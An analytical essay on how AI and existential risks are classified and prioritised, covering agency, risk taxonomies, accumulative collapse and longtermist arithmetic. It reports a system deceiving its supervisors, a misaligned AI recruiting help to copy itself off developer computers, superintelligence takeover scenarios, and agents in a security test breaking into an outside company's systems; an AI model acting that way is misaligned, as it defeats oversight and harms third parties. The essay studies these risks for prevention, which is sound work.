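Torres argues that researchers should treat superintelligence as an agent, though they usually treat it as a dangerous technology. Many kinds of people can use narrow AI, which handles only a limited range of tasks, as a tool. But Torres thinks a system with at least human-level intelligence becomes an agent that makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. It would still need tools to destroy humanity. It might take over automated laboratories to make a pathogen, or send false signals to early-warning systems so that states fired nuclear weapons at each other.

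This claim holds only if "agent" does not imply human feelings or motives. Torres's definition requires just the capacity to choose one's own actions. A machine could be dangerous without malice. If its goal were to end human sadness, it might kill everyone, since there would be no sadness without people. The claim does require that the machine's behaviour be organised around a goal and that it can select steps no person specified. If people had to approve every step, the machine would be a tool, however intelligent it was.

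It is less clear what makes a goal the machine's own. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, which can only form sub-goals and carry out plans. In a driverless taxi, for example, the passenger chooses the destination and the car works out how to get there. That is enough freedom for Bostrom's disaster, in which a person sets the goal and the machine chooses lethal means to achieve it. Torres's argument therefore holds as long as a goal guides the machine's behaviour, whoever supplied it.

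Torres is less convincing in tying agency to human-level intelligence. Chai and Railton treat agency as a set of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
- having goals
- estimating the value of possible actions
- choosing between them
- planning and monitoring its progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
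- doing all this without outside control

By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a little agency. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures more accurately than the best scientists, is not usually considered an agent, because it takes no actions. A specialised system can therefore be highly skilled with little or no agency. Assessing agential risks requires considering what a system can do without supervision as well as how intelligent it is.

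An agent can also be a tool. A hired killer, for example, makes decisions while serving someone else's purposes. If a terrorist ordered an AI agent to attack a power grid, both would be agents, and the AI would also be the terrorist's tool. Torres allows for a similar case, in which programmers deliberately build a hostile superintelligence. The programmers would then be agential risks too, although the machine would be the immediate cause of the disaster. Torres's argument remains valuable because it gives researchers a reason to study what a system is trying to achieve as well as what it can do.

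### What current schemes sort by

Newer schemes for AI avoid choosing between tools and agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from very capable AI. It distinguishes four areas of risk, mainly by who, if anyone, intends harm.

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately causes harm with the system, against the developer's wishes. A hacker might use it to attack a water supply.
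- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give its supervisors persuasive answers that it has represented internally as false.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. People might hand over political and economic decisions to AI until humanity gradually lost control.

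Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" in an unusually broad sense. They count a system as knowing the reason for its behaviour if that reason lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it. A program that rejects loan applicants from a minority group because of a bias it learned in training is therefore misaligned, even if it has no plan to harm anyone. By contrast, a chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it where the user was.

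Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each needs different remedies. Developers can reduce misuse by restricting who can access dangerous abilities. They can address misalignment by supervising training more closely and limiting what a system could do if the training failed. Ordinary safety testing helps with mistakes, while structural risks often need new norms or institutions. The areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it off the developer's computers.

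The four areas also omit deliberate harm by developers. Suppose the developers themselves are Bostrom's small group, and they build a superintelligence to rule the world. This isn't misuse, because misuse must go against the developer's intent. It isn't misalignment or a mistake either, since the system does what its developers want, and structural risks cover only harms that nobody intends. Shah and colleagues accept that their areas are not exhaustive. A company planning its own precautions has little use for a category covering its own deliberate wrongdoing, but a government would need one.

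Misclassifying a risk could make matters worse, because a remedy for one kind of risk can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want could be more useful to terrorists as well as to doctors. Suppose better alignment cut the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 4 to 1 per cent but raised the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 1 to 5 per cent. The total would rise from about 5 to 6 per cent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some forms of alignment could in principle avoid this trade-off, and that good governance and controls on what AI systems can do would also reduce misuse.

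*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that collects the categories other people have used. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. Each of these three classifications also has an "other" option.

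Slattery and colleagues had enough information to classify 1,480 of the risks in this way. In 21 per cent of those, the description either gave the interaction between people and AI as the cause or left the cause unclear. The tool-or-agent problem is therefore common in published descriptions of AI risk, not only in thought experiments about superintelligence. These figures count descriptions, so they do not measure how likely or serious the risks are. Just 7 per cent of the documents covered risks from interactions between AI agents, perhaps only because most were published before such systems were common.

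*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to one class. It also mentions a simpler scheme that divides the risks of advanced AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The table compares these schemes and shows where Bostrom's giant calculator would fall in each.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Categories | The giant calculator |
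|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Who intends harm, and so which remedies apply | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment |
| Three-part scheme in Chin | The broad source of the harm | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunction |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | Human, AI or other; intentional, unintentional or other; before deployment, after it or other | Caused by AI after deployment; intent unclear |
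| Chin | Seven separate features | Intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order | A single AI acting competently; intent can vary |

The MIT taxonomy defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal but does not specify whose goal, so it is unclear whether the calculator example counts as intentional. If the machine had modelled the consequences of its plan, the questioner's death was an expected outcome for the machine but not for the questioner.

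Among Chin's dimensions, "competency" separates harm caused by a system's abilities from harm caused by its failures. "Polarity" is the number of agents involved, and "linearity" is whether the harm follows a simple chain of causes or builds through feedback. "Reach" is whether the harm extends beyond those directly involved, and "order" separates direct effects from later ones, such as political unrest after AI has put many people out of work.

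Together the dimensions allow 192 combinations, which makes Chin's scheme much more detailed than the others but also harder to apply consistently. Chin describes the competency involved in a gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place and "competent" in another. Chin also classes the reach of biological and chemical attacks as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, although most victims of a released pathogen would have no connection with the attack. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective. They are most useful for showing that two risks with similar names need different precautions. A sudden loss of control involves one very capable AI system, so Chin would concentrate on stopping people from building it. A gradual loss involves many systems that people find useful, so most precautions would have to come later, as society adopts the systems.

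### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, similarly distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources it needs for its goal. An accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that gradually make society less able to recover, until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh thinks the literature has concentrated on decisive risks, and quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is a "single decisive event".

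Decisive and accumulative catastrophes differ in how they start and spread, as well as in speed. A decisive catastrophe has one source, and its effects spread through every important system because nothing can check them. An accumulative one begins with many AI systems, each affecting part of the economy, politics or the armed forces, and their effects make each other worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imaginary world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, and public trust in government keeps falling. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

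Schemes that classify single events are poorly suited to a series of AI disruptions whose harm adds up. On Bostrom's grid, each early disruption would be endurable, and the grid does not show that together they could become crushing. The formula that Greaves discusses has the same problem, because it measures how much of the future's expected value one event destroys. If each of 100 disruptions removed 1 per cent of the remaining value, together they would remove about 63 per cent, but no single one would come close to the threshold for an existential catastrophe. One could treat the whole series as a single event, but only after deciding which disruptions belong to it.

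The one dramatic event in Kasirzadeh's story is a cyberattack, so a scheme based on events could classify the whole catastrophe as misuse of AI by hackers. That would leave out the fragility of the society they attacked, since the same attack on a healthier society might have caused only a few terrible weeks. If a large shock of some kind arrives every ten years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing permanent collapse, the risk over a century is about 0.1 per cent. If society becomes so fragile that each shock has a 1 in 100 chance, the risk rises to about 9.6 per cent, although the shocks are no more frequent. Stopping one group of hackers would leave most of that risk in place because other shocks could still cause collapse.

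The accumulative route also differs from structural risk. Kasirzadeh's imaginary world includes criminals who use AI to make weapons and governments that use it to control people. Those harms are intentional, so Shah and colleagues would not call them structural, though the way they combine might be. It is also unclear how slow a structural risk has to be. Shah and colleagues say its cause lasts long enough that people would in principle have plenty of time to respond. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent for a gradual loss of control, automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares, and prices rebounded within half an hour. The crash was structural if its cause was the spread of automated trading over several years, but not if its cause was the way the programs reacted to each other over a few minutes.

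One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could be worldwide, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent, and the story of 2040 includes no explanation of what would prevent people from rebuilding.

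Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems well enough to predict the result. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity realistic and wants researchers to develop early warnings and computer simulations. This is a reasonable research plan, but it does not yet give governments a threshold at which to act.

Some AI scenarios have no final shock. In Chin's account of gradual loss of control, AI systems take over more and more work until people can no longer earn a living and have lost their autonomy. It would be hard to name the year in which the catastrophe happened, even afterwards. Categories based on outcomes fit this scenario better than those based on causes, because they already allow for gradual losses.

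Kasirzadeh concludes that the two kinds of risk need different institutions. Decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. A country could do both, and the distinction matters mainly for ensuring that it neglects neither.

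### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was not a global catastrophe. OpenAI did not intend it, but the agents that carried it out were goal-directed.

By outcome it is easy to classify, as a local and endurable harm. The causal schemes give less uniform answers.

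| Scheme | Category | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | It would be a mistake if the agents lacked the information to tell that the target was off limits |
| Three-part scheme in Chin | Malfunction | It would be malicious use if a person had ordered the attack |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal taxonomy | Caused by AI; intentional for the agents but not for OpenAI | The timing depends on whether a test that reaches outside systems counts as deployment |
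| Chin | Competent, caused by AI, multi-agent, with effects on an outside party | Intent again depends on whether it means the agents' or OpenAI's |
| Torres, 2016 | An error by OpenAI | It would also be a deliberate act by the AI if the systems had enough agency to count as agents |
| The seven origin classes | Accident | It would be an unseen risk if nobody had foreseen that a test could escape its limits |

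Some of these differences would change the remedy. Calling the breach misuse would suggest stricter checks on customers, but those would not have helped because OpenAI was running the agents itself. If the cause was misalignment, developers would need to change how they train and supervise their systems. They could start by looking for what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, in which a flaw in how developers define success encourages unwanted behaviour. If the agents only lacked information, clearer limits on the task might have been enough.

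Other measures would be worth taking whichever label is right. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring, in case attempts to align it fail. Securely isolating the test would have protected Hugging Face whether the agents were misaligned or badly informed. Better controls at one company could have prevented the breach, which is also a reason not to call it structural, even though more than one agent took part.

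The number of agents still matters for prevention. The seven origin classes are based on the number of people involved, so an attack by AI agents under one company's control belongs with the risks that only a few people create. That makes sense for assigning responsibility, but supervising a group of agents that can communicate differs from supervising one. Chin's multi-agent category accounts for this difference, and its suggested precautions include mapping how agents interact, a step that a developer who tested each agent separately might overlook.

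## From a category to a research priority

Calling a risk existential does not by itself show that researchers should study it before other risks. The argument for giving such risks priority has four premises:

1. An existential catastrophe would be far worse than any other disaster.
2. Some existential catastrophes are likely enough to matter.
3. Research can make them less likely.
4. Few people work on them, so one more researcher can achieve more than in a crowded field.

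If all four are true, research on existential risks should usually come first. But classifying a risk as existential establishes only the first premise. For example, an exploding star could make Earth uninhabitable, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that such explosions happen near Earth only once every 250 to 500 million years, and nobody knows how to prevent one. Research on preventing one would be a poor use of money, even though the catastrophe might be existential.

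Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called "maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome. An OK outcome is any future without an existential catastrophe. He offers the rule to people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepts that they may have other moral aims too.

### Why extinction might be so much worse

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the first war. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

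With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit's view therefore depends on people who have not yet been born. Bostrom estimated how many there could be by supposing that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century:

(10^9 people × 10^9 years) ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

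That is more than a million times the number of people alive today. The estimate is deliberately low, since it assumes nobody ever settles another planet. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites estimates as high as 10^58 lives, which count simulated people on computers across a large part of the universe.

Bostrom derives a priority from the number of lives by also assuming that their value adds up and does not depend on when people live. On those assumptions, reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

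### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose two research programmes cost the same. Programme A studies a hazard with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction, and would reduce that chance by 1 per cent. Programme B studies a hazard with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10 million people, and would reduce that chance by 10 per cent.

Programme A would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100 million, and programme B would lower the probability of a disaster that kills 10 million people by one in 1,000. B's reduction is 100,000 times as large, so A is the better choice only if extinction is more than 100,000 times as bad as 10 million deaths.

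| Lives counted | How much worse extinction is | Expected lives saved by A | Expected lives saved by B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 800 times | 80 | 10,000 | B |
| 10^16 possible future lives | 1 billion times | 100 million | 10,000 | A |

Both rows use the same hazards, probabilities and research results. The ranking changes only because the second row includes people who do not exist yet.

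A reader can prefer A without accepting the full estimate of 10^16 lives. The two programmes are equally valuable if extinction would mean the loss of a trillion lives. A population of a billion would reach that total in 100,000 years, about half as long as modern humans have already existed.

### Is it bad if people never exist?

On a "person-affecting" view of ethics, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but people who were never born would lose nothing. Someone who holds this view would use the first row of the table and choose programme B.

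Extinction can still matter a great deal on such views. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. But those reasons would also apply to a war that killed 99 per cent of people, so they do not explain why the last 1 per cent should make such a difference.

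One reply to the person-affecting view is that it has trouble with harms to future people. Suppose a government uses up a country's farmland over two centuries. Its policy also changes who meets whom, so the hungry people living at the end would not have been born under a different policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, yet most people would say that the government acted wrongly. This is a good reason to care how well future people live, but a weaker reason to care how many there are, because someone could condemn the policy without thinking that anyone has a duty to increase the population.

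Another reply is that future lives need to count only a little. If each one counted for a thousandth as much as a life today, 10^16 future lives would still count for as much as 10 trillion lives today, ten times what programme A needs.

The disagreement also matters less when extinction is more likely. Research that reduced an extinction risk by 1 per cent would save, on average, more than 10,000 of the people alive today if the risk was above 1 in 8,000. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and reducing that by 1 per cent would save about 2.7 million people on average. Anyone who accepts his figure can give the research priority over programme B without counting future generations. The person-affecting view makes the most difference for improbable hazards, such as asteroid impacts.

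### How much future is there to lose?

Even if it matters that people exist in the future, each additional period in which humanity flourishes might add less value than the one before. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, says that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether this is so. If each century were worth 1 per cent less than the previous one, an endless future would be worth only as much as 100 centuries at full value. With a billion people in each century, that is 100 billion lives, a tenth of what programme A needs.

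A defender of Bostrom could ask why a happy life should matter less because other people were happy earlier. The person living it would enjoy it just as much. Someone who mainly values achievements, such as great art or scientific discovery, has a better reason to think later centuries add less, because people might already have made many of the most important discoveries.

Giving less weight to lives that begin later has an even larger effect. If the weight of a life fell by 1 per cent for every year before it began, a steady population of a billion would count for only about a billion lives in total, however long it lasted. Bostrom's result therefore depends on his assumption that timing doesn't matter.

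The future could also be short. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. A humanity that survives the present century can then expect to last 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the chance of surviving it by r, so the expected gain is:

r × (1/r) = 1 century

If the risk is 20 per cent, humanity gains 20 percentage points of survival multiplied by five centuries, which is one century. If the risk is 1 per cent, the gain is one percentage point multiplied by 100 centuries, which is also one century. A more dangerous world does not strengthen the case for prevention in this model, because people who survive one danger will probably die from another fairly soon.

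If the risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, the expected future would be six centuries, or about 48 billion lives at today's population. Programme A would then save 480 lives on average, fewer than B. A would save more than B only if the risk were below about 1 in 125 per century.

But the risk need not stay the same. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that a civilisation that had spread between the stars and lasted for millions of years would have escaped any near-term danger of extinction. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity reaches such safety and has 10^16 descendants. The expected number is still 10 trillion, so programme A is the better choice. The case for studying unlikely extinction risks therefore depends on there being some danger now and some chance that the distant future will be very safe. That chance can be small, but nobody has a good way to tell whether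 it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

### Lasting damage from smaller disasters

Parfit's comparison assumes that survivors would eventually recover. The example makes a similar assumption about programme B, because it counts the 10 million deaths but no effects on later generations.

That assumption matters a lot when the number of future lives is large. If the smaller disaster permanently reduced the population by one part in 100,000, it would eliminate 100 billion of the 10^16 future lives. Programme B would then save 100 million lives on average, as many as programme A.

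Bostrom believed that even the worst disasters so far had made no significant difference to humanity's long-term prospects. Cremer and Kemp think nobody knows enough to say. They call it one of the great unanswered questions of history whether a single global catastrophe could fundamentally change humanity's course. Populations have often recovered from wars and plagues, which supports Bostrom, but a disaster can also change which governments and ideas survive. A lasting effect as small as one part in 100,000 would be impossible to detect in the historical record.

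*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a related objection to maxipok. It argues that people can substantially influence the long-term future without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe, so following maxipok can lead to poor or even harmful decisions. Concentrating only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were all either extremely good or close to worthless, because there would be little in between to improve.

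Suppose instead that there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and that a future without one would be worth 50 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Policy X would raise the chance to 80.1 per cent. Policy Y would leave the chance unchanged but raise the average from 50 to 51, perhaps by making political institutions fairer. X adds 0.05 to the expected value and Y adds 0.8, which is sixteen times as much, but someone following maxipok would choose X.

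Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb, so it allows for exceptions like this. He could also doubt that anyone knows how to improve a future thousands of years away, and point out that a catastrophe this century is closer and easier to study. That is a fair point about policy Y, but in making it he would concede that the choice depends on what people can achieve as well as on the category.

### Values built into the definition

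Cremer and Kemp object that the usual definitions of existential risk already include the judgement that makes these risks a priority. They call the dominant school of thought the "techno-utopian approach" and say that it combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism, which sees value in people developing into beings with far longer lives and greater abilities
- total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being and so favours creating more happy people
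- strong longtermism, which holds that people should sometimes choose whatever is best for the far future

Someone who accepts all three will see the loss of a vast technological future as the worst thing that could happen, but someone who mainly values justice or freedom may not. Cremer and Kemp point out that a comfortable plateau, even a billion years of fair and sustainable life, counts as an existential catastrophe, as does an early nuclear war that kills everyone.

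Bostrom's low estimate of future lives makes this objection more pressing. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would produce 10^16 lives, whether or not their technology improved. Losing those lives would make extinction terrible, but a peaceful plateau would include all of them, so the estimate is no evidence that a plateau would be terrible too. Bostrom's case against the plateau therefore has to rest on his claim that advanced technology would allow far more lives or much better ones. He need not say that a plateau would be as bad as extinction, but if he doesn't, the category alone is not enough to decide which of the two should take priority.

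Cremer and Kemp think that few people hold this combination of beliefs. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey asked the general public about extinction. Other studies they cite found that people's views about adding future people depend on context and on how the question is worded. The full set of beliefs is plausibly rare, but this evidence does not show how most people would rank programmes A and B.

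Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular beliefs can be true, but they object to a small and unusual group deciding which dangers everyone else has to live with. One reply is that people with other values already dominate most areas of research, so a small field does no harm by attracting people who care about the distant future. This reply works well for a scholar choosing a subject or a donor spending private money, but less well when the same scholars advise governments, since their advice may affect people who had no say in it.

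Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but he does not specify what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a long discussion of what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot tell which risks threaten humanity's potential until they have decided what it is. They admit that the problem is less serious for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. It is more serious for a proposal such as slowing down technology, which one person could see as a precaution and another as a loss of potential.

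They recommend studying four questions separately: how likely global catastrophes are, how likely extinction is, whether and why extinction would be bad, and what kinds of society are good. A volcanologist could then estimate the chance of an eruption without taking a position on the value of future people. Separating the questions would also prevent the media's common mistake of reporting Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

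Anyone choosing between research programmes must still combine the answers, because the choice between A and B needs both a probability and a view about future lives. Keeping the two separate doesn't remove the value judgement, but it lets a government replace the researcher's values with those of its citizens.

### Likelihood, research and neglect

Many estimates of existential risk are too uncertain to support a firm ranking. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that published estimates of the chance that one particle collider would cause a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million, a 500-fold difference. If the hazard in programme A were 500 times as likely as researchers thought, A would save 40,000 people alive today on average and rank above B even without counting future generations.

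Opinions about artificial intelligence also vary widely. In a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or an equally bad outcome, depending on how the question was framed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that many leading researchers think such outcomes highly unlikely. The survey shows that the concern is common among specialists, but they have no past cases to check their estimates against.

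Uncertainty can skew research either towards risks that are easy to measure or towards speculative ones. Bostrom warned that funding tends to go to risks that are easy to study. Turchin and Denkenberger think that policymakers tend to overestimate asteroid risk and underestimate the risk from AI. Cremer and Kemp worry that speculative dangers receive too much attention, because nobody can rule out speculation about them, whereas data limit what anyone can claim about climate change. Both concerns could be right about different funders, since a government agency may prefer a project with measurable results, while a donor looking for the worst possible outcome may prefer a danger that nobody has been able to measure.

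The third premise, that research can reduce existential risks, also needs evidence for each project. Research can increase a risk by making a dangerous technology easier to build or by encouraging a harmful response. Cremer and Kemp criticise *The Precipice* for recommending research into safely aligned advanced AI instead of a delay or halt to its development. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note the concern that people could use the prospect of extinction to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule.

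A very large future magnifies mistakes as much as successes. If programme A had a 60 per cent chance of reducing the risk by 1 percentage point and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount, it would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points on average. With 10^16 lives at stake, that would save an average of 20 trillion lives. If the two chances were reversed, an average of 20 trillion would be lost. Anyone who justifies a project by the size of the future should therefore be especially careful to check that it will not backfire.

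The evidence that existential risk is neglected as a research topic is becoming dated. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes Bostrom's comparison from 2013, when Scopus held 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on "human extinction". Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched the same database for work up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", with a steep rise from about 2010. The search terms differ, so these figures do not measure growth since Bostrom's count.

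Like the JSTOR counts, these searches are weak evidence of neglect, because thousands of scientists study influenza and the climate without using the word "existential". A researcher planning a new project needs to know whether anyone is working on the particular question it would answer. A virologist, for example, might find that many teams are developing vaccines but almost nobody is working out how to keep water and power running if most workers fall ill.

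### A scale for severity and probability

Turchin and Denkenberger designed a scale that combines how bad a disaster would be with how likely it is. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. Turchin and Denkenberger's scale has six colours, based mainly on the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years, and each colour corresponds to a level of action that two other researchers had proposed.

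| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and programmes | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes and public investment | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb | Full-scale nuclear war |
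| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | Uncontrolled AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy organized around preventing extinction | A crisis about to start a world war |

Most of the bands are wide because Turchin and Denkenberger think experts can rarely estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten. They also argue that more precision would seldom change what people should do. Governments would need to take almost the same action whether an asteroid had a 5 or a 25 per cent chance of hitting Earth.

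The scale also covers disasters that would not kill everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that any global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least a billion people, has at least a 1 per cent chance of leading to human extinction. They give a collapse of civilisation a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these probabilities by their estimates for particular disasters reproduces the colours they chose.

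| Disaster this century | Estimated chance | Chance that it leads to extinction | Result | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact causing a global catastrophe | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% | Green |
| Supervolcanic eruption, if it ended civilisation | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | Yellow |
| Natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Yellow |
| Loss of a tenth of the world's food production, if it killed as large a share of people | 63% (1% a year) | 1% | 0.6% | Orange |
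| Nuclear war ending civilisation | About 10% | 10% | 1% | Orange |

The colours are only as reliable as the two assumed rates. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a much lower estimate from the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that nobody would survive a severe nuclear winter at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. With Oman's figures, a 10 per cent chance of such a war would imply an extinction risk of 0.0001 to 0.001 per cent. Nuclear war would then be green, or at most on the border with yellow, and the recommended response would fall from a vast national project to minor tax incentives. Part of the gap between the estimates may arise because survivors of a collapse could die out much later, but that is also a matter of judgement.

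Turchin and Denkenberger place AI less consistently. They use it as the example of a red risk, with a 10 to 100 per cent chance of extinction, but list it at between 1 and 10 per cent in their table of risks by size. They allow experts to raise or lower a colour to reflect urgency, preventability or links with other risks, and leave the detailed rules to develop through use. This flexibility makes disagreement more likely. They report no test of whether people working separately would give the same hazard the same colour. A simple test would be to give several experts the same descriptions and compare their answers.

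A colour is also little help in deciding which research to fund. The actions in the table describe a general level of effort, and some would be useless against particular hazards. Rationing, for example, would not make an AI system safer. Turchin and Denkenberger recognise that a probability does not show how preventable a risk is. They suggest that later work should consider how neglected and solvable each problem is, or rate possible interventions instead of risks. Rating interventions would be closer to the choice between programmes A and B.

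### Governments and funders

In 2022 the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Sundaram and Mani say it calls for the government to assess these risks and account for them in national disaster planning. The Act covers events severe enough to cause the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure across whole systems, or to cause "significant harm to human civilization".

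This threshold is much lower than the one for existential risk, because the harm need not be permanent. A long failure of several national power grids could qualify even if everyone survived. The lower threshold is sensible for a government, which has a duty to protect its citizens from disasters they could recover from. But a danger covered by the Act may not meet Bostrom's standard or deserve priority on account of future generations.

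The Act names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani find the criteria for choosing these examples unclear. The list puts asteroid impacts beside pandemics, although by Turchin and Denkenberger's estimates, a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is about 1,000 times as likely as an impact that causes a global catastrophe. Officials would need such figures before deciding how to divide a budget.

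Most international rules sort dangers by cause. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, covers both a small germ attack and one that could kill billions. Sundaram and Mani think it is unclear whether the bodies that deal with biological and nuclear threats consider the most extreme cases. Classifying dangers by severity could prompt officials to ask what would happen if an outbreak were a thousand times larger than the one in their plan.

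Classification by severity can also draw attention away from serious dangers. Sundaram and Mani describe an argument that low estimates leave volcanic hazards underfunded. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of an eruption that could threaten civilisation this century at 1 in 6, and they consider Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes far too low.

The two figures measure different things, so both could be right. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, and most large eruptions would not cause one. If the chance of such an eruption is 1 in 6, Ord's figure implies that about 1 in 1,700 of them would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Cassidy and Mani still have a good point about funding, because someone who saw only the smaller number might ignore an eruption that was fairly likely to happen and could leave a billion people short of food.

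It is hard to tell how much any classification has affected funding. Cremer and Kemp say that institutions working on existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. The idea of existential risk may have persuaded some of these donors, or they may have become worried about pandemics or AI for other reasons and used the label afterwards. A better way to measure the label's effect would be to ask grant-makers to divide a budget between the same hazards, with half of them seeing the word "existential" and half seeing only the estimated deaths and probabilities.

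### Hazards missing from the lists

A ranking can include only the hazards that its makers have thought of. Turchin and Denkenberger's scale covers synthetic biology and describes an attack with hundreds of engineered viruses, but it does not mention mirror bacteria, which leading biologists warned about in 2024. Someone who had used the scale to choose projects in biology could have spent the whole budget on viruses. A list also cannot describe in detail the dangers of technologies that nobody has developed yet.

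Avin and colleagues suggest using their classification to search for unknown hazards. Researchers could take each combination of a critical system and a way for harm to spread, and ask whether anything could harm that system in that way. For example, they might ask what could damage soil microbes worldwide by travelling through the air, even if no known hazard does so. Avin and colleagues accept that checking every combination could still miss hazards, since their list includes only the critical systems that people have thought of.

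Funders can set money aside for this kind of search, and for defences that would help against many dangers. The US Act allows for some surprises by including emerging technologies in general. But that entry, like Bostrom's "something unforeseen", is too broad for officials to rank against asteroids or pandemics.
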